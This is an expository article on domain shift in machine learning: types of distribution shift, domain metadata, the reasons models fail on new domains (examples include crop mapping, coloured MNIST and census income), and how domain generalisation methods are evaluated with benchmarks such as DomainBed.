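# Out-of-distribution generalisation under domain shift, and the use of domain metadata to reuse models on new domains

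## What a domain is and what can change between domains

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to predict well on data that differ statistically from its training data. A common obstacle is domain shift, which occurs when people train a model on data from certain hospitals, countries or proteins and then apply it to a new one, where it often does worse.

Crop mapping is a good example because the loss is large and some of its causes are visible. In *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models*, Brood, Dumeur and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks from scratch to assign one of seven crops to each 10-metre pixel, using a year of satellite measurements. They trained each network on one of four areas, one in Denmark, one in Austria and two in France, then tested it on held-out patches of that area and on the other three areas.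 They measured performance with macro F1, which combines, for each crop, how many of its pixels the classifier finds and how many of its finds are right, and then averages over crops (100 is perfect). The networks averaged 89.0 on their own areas and 56.2 on the others. In Denmark, the network trained there scored 92.0, while those trained elsewhere averaged 56.8.

Winter barley accounts for some of the errors. Brood and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on top of four pretrained networks. In Denmark, the classifiers trained on Austrian data identified less than half as much of the winter barley as those trained on Danish data. They classified most of the missed pixels as winter wheat or winter triticale, a cross of wheat and rye. The Danish-trained classifiers mistook 11% of the barley for wheat, and the Austrian-trained ones mistook almost three times as much. The confusion with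 triticale appeared only with Austrian training, and triticale is more common in the Austrian data than in the Danish.

### Domains as distributions

Let X be the input, here the year of measurements, and Y the label, here the crop. A domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of measurements and crop. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses "domain" as a synonym for such a distribution. The definition doesn't depend on geography, so a domain can also be a hospital, a protein or a person who labels text. Whoever builds the dataset decides how finely to divide it into domains. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten test datasets, has 5 domains in a set of tissue slides (hospitals), 323 in a set of wildlife photographs (cameras) and about 120,000 in a set of molecules (structural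 families).

Koh and colleagues write the training and test data as two mixtures of the same list of domains:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}}\,P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}}\,P_d$$

Here P_d is the distribution of domain d, and the weight q_d is the share of the data that comes from it. If someone trains a model on Austria and the two French areas in equal parts and then maps Denmark, each of the three training domains has a training weight of one third and a test weight of zero, and Denmark has a training weight of zero and a test weight of one. Domain shift in the strict sense means that, as in this example, no domain has a positive weight in both training and test.

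The standard way to train on several domains is to mix their data and look for the single function with the lowest average error. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or pooled training. Take N training domains, a set S_i of n_i labelled examples from domain i, and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is. The version of Zhu and colleagues averages the loss within each domain, which gives L_i, and then picks the function for which the mean of those averages is lowest:

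$$L_i(f)=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_i}\ell\big(f(x),\,y\big) \qquad\qquad \hat f_{\text{pool}}=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{L_1(f)+\dots+L_N(f)}{N}$$

The function f receives only x, so it must give the same answer to the same input in every domain. In effect, it learns the average domain. This formula gives every domain equal weight in that average, whereas a plain mean over all examples gives a country with ten times as many images ten times the influence.

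### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The usual names for shifts identify which factor changes and which stays fixed. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) formally defines the first two.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes between domains, but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, if two hospitals stain their tissue slides differently, their images differ in colour, but the same image would get the same diagnosis at either hospital.

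*Label shift* changes the label frequencies, P(Y), and leaves P(X | Y) alone. In the land-cover data of *BELDE* (2026), trees make up 35% of the European training set and 59% of one of the test sets. (Those shares establish only half of the definition. A pure label shift would also require the forests to look alike from above.)

*Posterior drift* is a change between domains in P(Y | X), the distribution of labels given the input. For example, two annotators read the same sentence and only one marks it offensive.

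The terms for these shifts vary between papers. Tasche lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses "concept shift" only when P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same, which is a narrower condition than posterior drift.

The categories also overlap. Suppose that, in two countries, a pattern of measurements is twice as likely in a barley field as in a wheat field. In the first country the two crops are equally common, so Bayes' rule gives a pixel with that pattern a 2/3 probability of being barley. In the second, wheat is four times as common as barley, so the probability is (2 × 0.2) / (2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 1/3, and wheat becomes the better guess. Only the crop frequencies differ, but the best prediction for the same input changes,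 so a label shift has produced posterior drift. This kind of drift is fairly benign because anyone with the national crop statistics could correct for it. Drift between annotators is harder to correct, because knowing how often each annotator uses the word "offensive" would not reveal which sentences they disagree about.

P(Y | X) can also change without changing the best prediction. If the probability of barley falls from 0.9 to 0.7, barley is still the best prediction. A change in P(Y | X) matters for a classifier only if it changes the best prediction, and the theory of Zhu and colleagues is about domains where it often does.

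Real domains tend to differ in several of these respects at once. Austria and Denmark grow different mixes of crops, and the timing of growth probably differs too, because it depends on the regional climate. A difference in timing changes how a given crop looks over the year, P(X | Y), so it is not a label shift, and a curve that means barley in one country may mean wheat in the other. Labelling conventions can also differ. In a parallel test on tree species by Brood and colleagues, "larch" means a stand of larch alone in the French data, but a stand in which larch is the main species in the German and Polish data.

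Tasche studies factorizable joint shift, which is one way to make such combinations tractable. It assumes that the ratio of the new distribution to the old one is a function of x multiplied by a function of y, which is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. This covers many shifts but not all. Tasche notes that some assumption is unavoidable, because unlabelled inputs from the new domain are not enough to predict its labels meaningfully if there is no restriction on how it may differ from the old one. Every method for unseen domains must therefore assume something about what stays the same between domains.

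### Four settings

Research on domain shift divides according to what the learner has from the test domain, and when.

| Setting | Is the test domain in the training data? | What the learner has from it | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | No | No labels | Low error on a new domain |
| Domain adaptation | No, but the learner knows the target in advance | Usually unlabelled inputs, during training | Low error on that one target |
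| Subpopulation shift | Yes, in a different proportion | Labelled examples, sometimes few | Low error on every domain, the worst included |
| Test-time adaptation | No | Unlabelled inputs, at the time of prediction | Low error on the inputs at hand |

Domain generalisation and domain adaptation can start from the same labelled data but have different goals. According to Zhu and colleagues, generalisation seeks a low expected error on a new domain drawn at random, while adaptation seeks a low error on one fixed domain. Someone who wants crop maps of thirty regions therefore has to know the regions beforehand and run an adaptation method for each, which is why Brood and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison.

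A real dataset can fit more than one row. Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a satellite image dataset used often in this literature, involves classifying images into 62 types of building or land use. In the version that Koh and colleagues prepared, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The test years are therefore new domains, which makes this a domain generalisation problem across time. It is also a subpopulation problem across regions, because all five world regions appear in both training and test data but Africa and Oceania supply far fewer images than the others.

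### Domain metadata

Domain metadata are facts that describe a whole domain and are available without any labels from it. Some are usually known even for a new domain. For example, a map-maker who has no labels from Denmark still knows where the country is.

The simplest domain metadata is map location, given either as coordinates or as a list of which countries border each other. A second kind comes from drug discovery, where the task is to predict how well a molecule binds to a protein. *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which introduces the method D3G, treats each protein as a domain. Binding experiments on a new protein are expensive, but databases of protein interactions already record how it relates to proteins with plenty of measurements. A third kind is an annotator's profile. Zhu and colleagues treat each annotator as a domain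 and use demographic facts such as age, which might be related to how a person reads a sentence.

In their notation the metadata M give partial information about the domain D, and they satisfy

$$P(X,Y\mid D,M)=P(X,Y\mid D)$$

Someone who already knew the domain's full distribution would learn nothing more from the metadata. The metadata are useful because nobody knows that distribution.

A label gives the answer for one example, whereas metadata describe a whole domain. The latitude of Denmark, for instance, applies to every Danish pixel but does not give the label of any of them. Metadata also provide more information than a domain's name. The category "Denmark" is useless to a model that was not trained on it, but the country's coordinates can be used to calculate its distance from Austria and France.

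Researchers draw the line between metadata and unlabelled test data differently. Yao and colleagues keep the two separate and present it as an advantage that their method needs no inputs from the test domain beforehand. Zhu and colleagues allow a collection of unlabelled inputs to serve as metadata because it is also evidence about the domain. For a product reviewer, this could be the texts that the reviewer has written. Blanchard and colleagues, who first formulated domain generalisation in 2011 for a task in cell analysis, had already let the predictor use the distribution of inputs in the new domain. The narrower usage still marks a practical difference, because somebody has to collect a sample of inputs from the new domain, whereas a country's location is on record before the first image arrives.

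Domain metadata are not guaranteed to be useful for the task. In the crop data of Brood and colleagues, the loss from changing areas grew with the distance between them. The correlation was strong, but the four areas made only six pairs. Their tree-species data showed no clear link with distance, but that test had only three domains, and their labelling conventions differed, so it could have missed a real effect.

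### Average and worst-domain scores

Suppose that a test set holds 900 images from domain A and 100 from domain B, and that two models reach these accuracies:

| | Domain A | Domain B | Average over images | Average over domains | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 50% | 86.0% | 70% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 86% | 70% | 84.4% | 78% | 70% |

Model 1 has the higher average over images because nine in ten images come from the domain where it performs well. Model 2 does better on the other two scores. The worst-domain score is a model's accuracy in the domain where it performs worst, and it is the relevant score if people in domain B will depend on the predictions.

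The gap can be large. With pooled training on FMoW, Koh and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 53.0% on the later images. Accuracy was 32.3% in Africa and between 55% and 60% in each of the other four regions. On images from the training years, the same models did better in Africa (69.1%) than in Asia, Europe or the Americas, so the weak region could not have been identified from those images. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) reports much higher pooled-training scores on this test, 67.1% on average and 47.6% in the worst region. Both scores are about 15 points higher, so the gap between them is nearly the same.

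They found a similar pattern in a task that estimates household wealth from satellite images. The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.78 over all images and 0.45 in the worse of the urban and rural groups. The measure itself may explain part of that gap, since a model that only distinguished towns from countryside would show some correlation over all images but little within either group.

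A worst-domain score can still hide failures within a domain, because it averages over the classes or examples in that domain. One pretrained network in the crop study had an average macro F1 of 48.9 when tested outside its training area, but its F1 for winter wheat was only 5.2 when it was trained on Danish data and tested on one of the French areas.

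## Why models fail on domains they were not trained on

A model does worse on a new domain for four common reasons. It may rely on a feature that correlates with the label only in the training domains. The new domain may contain inputs unlike any in the training data. The right answer for the same input may differ between domains, which is called posterior drift. The training data may also contain too few examples from some domains. One failure can have several of these causes, and a remedy for one cause can be useless or harmful when the failure has another.

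### Features that predict the label only in some domains

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures, and most of the camels stand in deserts. The network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then misclassifies cows on sandy beaches. Training on pooled data does not prevent this, because it favours whatever features lower the average error, and background colour is often easier to detect than an animal's shape.

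Such coincidences can come from the way people collect data. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aerial photographs that show towns in summer and countryside in winter, so a classifier could tell them apart by the light. Similarly, if one hospital uses a distinctive stain on its tissue slides and also sees more patients with a certain disease, the colour of the stain predicts the disease in the collected slides but not in slides from elsewhere.

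An experiment in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) varied the strength of such a coincidence. The researchers trained object detectors on datasets with an artificial colour bias and tested them on images with the same bias and on unbiased ones. As the bias rose from 0.75 to 0.9, the score for trucks rose by 4.2% on the biased images and fell by 21% on the unbiased ones, so testing only on biased images would have made the change look like an improvement.

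### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues also built a dataset in which every probability is known. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and treated each image as follows:

1. Give it a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
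3. Choose the colour that matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0), then swap it with probability 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.

The shape of the digit therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. Colour predicts it correctly 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

In an equal mix of the two training domains, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%. When the two indicate different labels, colour is more likely to be right, because the probability that colour is right and shape wrong is 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.21, while the probability of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.11. The most accurate rule for the pooled data is therefore to follow colour every time, and using shape as well would not improve accuracy.

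| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour, but reverse it in the test domain | 80% | 90% | 90% |

Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks whose accuracies were close to those in the first two rows. With pooled training, accuracy was 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. The training figure is above the 85% that the best general rule can reach, so the network had probably memorised some individual images. The test figure is above the 10% that colour alone would give, so shape must have had some influence. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.5% on the training domains and 73.0% on the test domain, just below the ceiling of 75%.

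The 90% in the last row is the highest accuracy any model could achieve in the test domain, calculated from the probabilities rather than measured in a training run. Colour is as informative there as in the second training domain, but its correlation with the label is reversed. The shape-only model is unaffected by this reversal because it ignores colour, but its accuracy is 15 points below the maximum for the same reason.

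Gaining those 15 points requires knowing which way colour correlates with the label in the new domain. A batch of unlabelled images could reveal this, though a single image cannot. Shape and colour suggest the same label for 65% of images in one training domain and 70% in the other, but for only 30% in the test domain. If shape still predicts the label as it did in training, the correlation between colour and label must have reversed.

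Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so its link to the label varies even within the training data. Mixing the two domains hides this difference. Invariant risk minimisation, a method by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses the difference to find features whose link to the label is stable.

### Inputs unlike any in the training data

A model can fail even when the relation between input and label is the same in every domain. Many functions fit the same training data equally well but disagree where there are no data. The model's predictions there depend on the kind of function it uses.

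Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, illustrate this with a label that rises and falls in waves as two inputs vary. A model can fill in small gaps in the training data from the surrounding points, but if a gap is as wide as a wave, the remaining points do not show that it contains one.

They then tested this on 40 real tabular datasets (tables with one row per example and one column per feature), where the task was to predict a number. They removed a connected region from the interior of each dataset and used it as the test set. They compared LightGBM, a popular method that combines many decision trees, with their own model, which adds up smooth curves that each depend on one or two features. The smooth model lost significantly less accuracy between ordinary test data and the removed regions (p = 0.006). A likely reason is that a decision tree predicts one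 constant value for a block of inputs, so it extends the value at the edge of a gap into the gap, while a smooth curve continues the trend. They used a search procedure to pick regions that were hard for models, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such gaps occur in practice.

Unfamiliar inputs also make it harder to tell whether the label rule has changed. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that P(Y | X) has no definite value in a domain for inputs that never occur there. For example, if Danish barley produces a pattern of measurements that no Austrian field ever produces, there is no answer to which crop that pattern indicates in Austria. A model trained on Austrian data that misclassifies the pattern has extrapolated badly, but the errors alone look the same as those caused by a difference in the label rule.

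### A label rule that differs

The coloured digits are also a case of posterior drift. Take a red 7, for which both shape and colour suggest label 1. If the two labels are equally common, the probability that the label is 1 is 92% and 96% in the training domains but 25% in the test domain, so the best prediction for the same image changes. The cow on the beach is different because the cow is recognisable from the photograph alone, and a network could ignore the background without losing accuracy.

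Posterior drift often arises because the input leaves out something that affects the label. Call the missing variable C. Even if the label depends on x and C in the same way everywhere, the probability of a label given x alone is an average over the values of C, and the domain d determines how common each value is:

$$P_d(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}P(y\mid x,c)\,P_d(c\mid x)$$

Suppose that graduates with a given job have a 70% chance of a high income if they speak fluent English and a 30% chance if they don't (these figures are invented). In a place where 90% of them are fluent, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. Where 20% are fluent, it is 38%. A model without a column for English must give the same estimate for both places, so it will be wrong in at least one.

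Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found a real case much like this. They trained XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, on census data from 20,000 Californians to predict from nine facts whether a person earns over $50,000. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, a drop of 10.3 points, and they attributed 89% of that drop to a change in the label rule. They found that the rule differed most among graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Those jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census. This raised accuracy to 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, which cut the drop to 2.1 points.

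Liu and colleagues call this case study a heuristic illustration, and they chose the feature after seeing the Puerto Rican results. But the improvement was large and appeared with all 22 algorithms they tried. The case study also shows that the type of shift depends partly on which inputs the dataset includes. Adding the feature turned much of the posterior drift into covariate shift, a difference in how many people speak English well.

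A model trained on data pooled from several domains can learn a trend that is false in every one of them. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated domains in which the outcome rises with the input. A hidden variable, whose average differed between domains, gave the domains with higher inputs lower outcomes overall. A straight line fitted to the pooled data therefore sloped downwards. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses in the merged data. When the researchers also gave the regression summary statistics of each domain's inputs, such as the mean, it recovered the upward slope.

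### Too little data from some domains

A domain that supplies 1% of the examples has little influence on pooled training. According to Crasto and Rolf, the model may then fail to learn the features that matter in the rare domain, or it may learn features from the common domains that are misleading in the rare one.

In a variation on the coloured digits, some of the training images come from the reversed domain and the rest from the domain where colour is right 90% of the time. If the reversed domain supplies 5% of the images, colour is still right 86% of the time overall, so the best single rule for the pooled data is to follow colour. That rule is only 10% accurate in the reversed domain, even though the model was trained on images from it. Shape becomes the better guide only when the reversed domain supplies more than about 19% of the images. The best single rule then scores 75% in both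 domains, whereas a model given each image's domain would score 90% in both.

Training a separate model for the rare domain would avoid this conflict, but that model would have few examples to learn from.

In practice it is hard to tell whether a model fails on a domain because it had little training data or for some other reason. On FMoW satellite images taken after the training years, Koh and colleagues' models did far worse in Africa than in other regions. Africa has few training images, but so does Oceania, where the models did far better. The gap also did not appear on images from the training years. The shortage of training images may have made the predictions for Africa more fragile, but something about the later African images must also have changed.

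Training on a mix of unequal domains does not always lead to a large gap between average accuracy and accuracy in the worst domain. Crasto and Rolf trained a network to recognise species in photographs from 14 biomes, such as deserts and types of forest. When the network was trained on data from all the biomes together, its accuracy was 58.8% on average and 53.1% in the worst biome.

### Which causes are common in practice

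Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, for tabular data. To split a drop in accuracy into parts, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Let P be the training domain and Q the new one. For a fixed model, let R_P(x) be its expected error on input x under the label rule of P, and R_Q(x) its expected error under the rule of Q. The method compares the two on a set of shared inputs S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both domains:

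$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{label rule}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

The middle part keeps the inputs fixed and changes only the rule. The outer parts keep the rule fixed and change only the inputs, first from P to S and then from S to Q. Liu and colleagues applied this to XGBoost classifiers and give these examples:

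| Prediction | Training data → test data | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to the label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address within a year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Income over $50,000 | California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
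| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

They picked these pairs to cover a range of shifts, and made the last one artificially by changing the mix of ages. A broader count is more informative. It covers the 169 pairs of domains where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and in 87.2% of them the label rule accounted for more than half of the drop. (The paper's introduction puts the share at 80%.) The count leaves out smaller drops, and most of the tasks use census records, which describe each person with a limited number of facts. It is strong evidence that posterior drift is common in data of this kind, but much weaker evidence about other kinds.

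Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, reached the same conclusion from 7,650 pairs. The two papers share authors and census data, so this is not independent confirmation.

Reddy and colleagues measured the drop in performance on datasets from TableShift, a collection of tabular prediction tasks with natural domains. On average, XGBoost scored 85.2% on the training domains and 77.0% on new ones, and a simple neural network fell from 83.6% to 73.3%. They attribute the drop to hidden variables, such as each US state's eligibility rules in the task of predicting which households receive food stamps. Their evidence is indirect. They showed that inputs, labels and the relation between them all differ across domains, which hidden variables would cause, but other factors could too.

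They also limited XGBoost to a strict selection of features that plausibly cause the outcome, and its accuracy on new domains fell to 69.9%. A looser selection gave 76.7%, almost the same as using every feature. This suggests that features linked to the label only in some domains were not the main problem in these data, since removing them should then have helped.

Chen and Xia studied enzymes, where each domain is a family of related proteins. The data come from a public competition to predict how much heat an enzyme can withstand, with 9,000 mutated enzymes from 180 families. Thousands of entrants struggled to predict the results for new families. To get around the problem of inputs that never occur in one of the domains, Chen and Xia pair each training input with similar inputs from the new domain. The average distance within pairs, S_input, measures how far the inputs have moved. The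 average difference between the labels within pairs, S_label, measures the change in the label rule. They prove that these limit the error on the new domain:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}\ \le\ \text{error}_{\text{train}}+L_h L'_\ell\,S_{\text{input}}+L_\ell\,S_{\text{label}}$$

Here L_h is the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the input. The other two constants limit how fast the loss can change with the prediction and with the label, and both equal 1 for the absolute error used in the paper.

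They trained a small neural network on 60 families and tested it on each of the other 120. The limit followed the actual error closely, and they concluded that the failure came mainly from differences in the label rule. This fits the results on census data, but their estimate of S_label also includes ordinary label noise. The 60 training families also had the lowest error in a preliminary run, so the contrast with the other 120 is probably greater than it would be in a random split.

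Changes over time may follow a different pattern. In the table above, changes in the label rule explain little of the drop between 2010 and 2017. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, uses summary statistics to roughly classify eight tasks on business records by type of shift. In four tasks the change was mainly in the inputs, and in the other four the label rule changed as well.

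Posterior drift is probably less common in image recognition. Liu and colleagues argue that the pixels usually contain most of the information needed to name an object, and that people in different places would give it the same name. They measured posterior drift in tabular data but not in images. Their argument also depends more on where the labels come from than on whether the inputs are images. Arjovsky and colleagues distinguish labels that people assign by looking at a picture from labels with another source, such as a biopsy result used to label an X-ray. Household wealth is a label of the second type because it comes from surveys, and the same kind of roof may belong to a rich household in one country and a poor one in another.

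### Why the cause matters for the remedy

The obvious remedy for a model that relies on a misleading feature is to make it ignore that feature. This doesn't reduce accuracy when the other features are enough to determine the answer, as in the cow example, but it lowers accuracy by 15 points on the coloured digits, where colour remains informative in every domain.

If a new domain has inputs unlike those in the training data, the model needs training examples of those inputs or a functional form that extrapolates well to them. Reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence than others, helps only when the training data already contains relevant examples. For instance, it can correct for a shortage of older people in the training data if at least some are included.

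Under posterior drift, more examples from the same training domains only make the estimate of the average rule more precise. Reweighting the domains moves that average closer to some of them and further from others. Better predictions require information about the domain itself, which can be a missing variable, some labels from the new domain, or metadata. Zhu and colleagues prove that metadata can help under posterior drift.

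Even a few labels can help if they are chosen well. In the Puerto Rican example, Liu and colleagues compared two ways of adding 250 labelled people to the Californian training data. Choosing them from the group where the label rule differed most raised accuracy more than choosing them at random.

The cause of failure also affects how to choose between models. Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy of 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings, in the training domain and in a new domain. When only the mix of ages changed, accuracy in the training domain explained 84% of the variation in accuracy in the new domain, so it was sensible to choose the model that did best in the training domain. For the shift between California and Puerto Rico, it explained only 19%.

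Splitting a drop in performance by cause requires labels from the new domain. Without them, a developer can leave out each training domain in turn, see what goes wrong there, and assume that the new domain is similar. This assumption can be wrong even within one country. Adding English proficiency as an input removed four fifths of the drop between California and Puerto Rico, but made no significant difference between California and South Dakota.

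## How performance on new domains is measured

Researchers estimate how well a model will do on a new domain by leaving one of their existing domains out of training and testing the model on it. They then repeat this with each of the other domains. The scores of competing methods often differ by about one point, and the choice of training settings or pretrained network can change scores by more than that.

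### Leaving out one domain at a time

Many papers follow the procedure of DomainBed, a software testbed for image classification that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). One of its datasets is PACS, which has 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. To test a method with sketches as the new domain, DomainBed users go through these steps:

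1. Shuffle the pictures of each style and split them into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate.
3. Train one network with each combination on the large parts of art, cartoons and photographs.
4. Pick one of the 20 networks by a selection rule chosen in advance.
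5. Measure the accuracy of that network on the large part of the sketches.

Researchers hold out each of the four styles in turn, test the model on the held-out style, and average the four accuracies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole procedure three times with new data splits, hyperparameters and starting weights, so their error margins include chance variation in the hyperparameter search.

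### Choosing settings without the test domain

Step 4 is the difficult one. Normally a developer keeps back some labelled data and picks the settings that score best on it, which works because those data resemble the ones the model will meet later. For a new domain there are no such data, so every selection rule involves a guess about what the new domain is like. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

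| Rule | Which settings win | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Those with the highest accuracy on the small parts of the training domains | The new domain resembles the training domains |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | Those that do best on average when each training domain in turn is left out as well | All domains are like random draws from one population |
| Test-domain validation (the "oracle") | Those with the highest accuracy on the small part of the hidden domain | Labels from the new domain are available |

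Oracle selection chooses a model using data from the test domain, which the domain generalisation problem doesn't allow. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept it as a valid way to compare methods, but they include it to see how much model selection could improve.

Selecting models by training-domain validation can fail badly, as DomainBed's results on the coloured digits show. DomainBed uses each of the three colour settings in turn as the test domain. When the reversed setting was the test domain and models were selected this way, all 14 methods scored between 9.8% and 10.5%, which is what a network gets by following the colour. A network that ignored colour would have scored about 75%, but it would not have been selected, because it would have scored lower on the validation images, where colour still predicts the label. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed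 for this kind of data, averaged 52.0% over the three test domains with training-domain validation and 67.7% with the oracle.

Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than training-domain validation, although it seems closer to the real task. Over all of DomainBed, pooled training averaged 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation, 66.6% with training-domain validation and 68.7% with the oracle. The coloured digits alone account for about 2.1 of the 3.4 points between the first two figures. Another likely reason for the gap is that the trial networks are trained on one domain fewer than the final network, so the settings that work best for them may not work best for it.

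The same problem affects the choice of when to stop training. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that saved versions of a network with high validation accuracy often did poorly on the test domain, and attributes this to misleading correlations in the validation data. Under subpopulation shift, choosing settings by worst-group accuracy gives much better results than choosing by average accuracy, but it requires a group label for every validation example. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) therefore counts this way of choosing settings as an oracle for any method meant to work without group labels.

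Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without its own selection rule is incomplete.

### How much methods gain over pooled training

DomainBed has seven datasets. The last two columns below give accuracy with training-domain validation for pooled training and for CORAL, the method with the highest average. CORAL trains a network to match the mean and covariance of its features across domains.

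| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | Pooled training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 links between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 70,000 | 10 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 10,729 | 5 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| PACS | 4 styles | 9,991 | 7 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Office-Home | 4 styles | 15,588 | 65 | 66.5 | 68.7 |
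| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife cameras | 24,788 | 10 | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles | 586,575 | 345 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| Average | | | | 66.6 | 67.5 |

Nine of the 13 alternatives did worse than pooled training on average, and CORAL beat it by 0.9 points. CORAL's gain was 0.5 points with the oracle and 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation (65.0% against 63.2%). The 1.8-point gain contradicts Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's statement that no method gains more than one point under any of the selection rules. They found none of the gains statistically significant, though three repetitions can't detect small differences reliably.

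A larger network helped more than any of the methods. Moving from 18 to 50 layers raised the accuracy of pooled training by 3.7 points. Earlier papers did not all use the same network, so some of the progress they reported may have come from the choice of network. Results also changed when someone else ran a method. RSC, which forces a network to do without its most active features, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but scored 85.2% in DomainBed, just below pooled training.

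Many of these methods should score close to the baseline because they add a penalty to pooled training. If the search over settings picks a tiny weight for the penalty, the method becomes almost the same as pooled training, so even a bad method is unlikely to score far below the baseline.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, then improved the baseline itself. They kept pooled training but let it run until validation accuracy stopped rising, retrained on the training and validation data together, started from better pretrained weights, and averaged the network's weights over the course of training. On the five DomainBed datasets that don't use digits, this raised accuracy from 64.2% to 68.9%, compared with 68.1% for the best earlier combination of methods. Removing weight averaging lowered accuracy the most, by 3 points. They used the domain labels only to put equal numbers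 of images from each domain in every batch.

Other methods improve less on a stronger baseline. MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to those of the pretrained network, gained 1.7 points over the old baseline and 0.5 over the new one. Teterwak and colleagues also trained a specialist network for each domain and averaged the specialists' weights. This scored 2 points above the old baseline but 2 points below averaging successive versions of one network trained on all the domains together, possibly because each domain had too little data. They averaged the specialists equally whatever the test domain, so the experiment doesn't test whether metadata could be used to select the useful ones.

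Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the exercise for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers six datasets and eight specialised methods, and they trained 7,402 networks for it. They describe the gains over pooled training as marginal. The averages for models trained on several domains are more favourable than that:

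| Task | Domains | Pooled training | Best method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video, sound, motion) | 3 kitchens | 63.0 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| Actions (video, sound, motion) | Humans, animals, cartoons | 67.9 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 4 operating conditions | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
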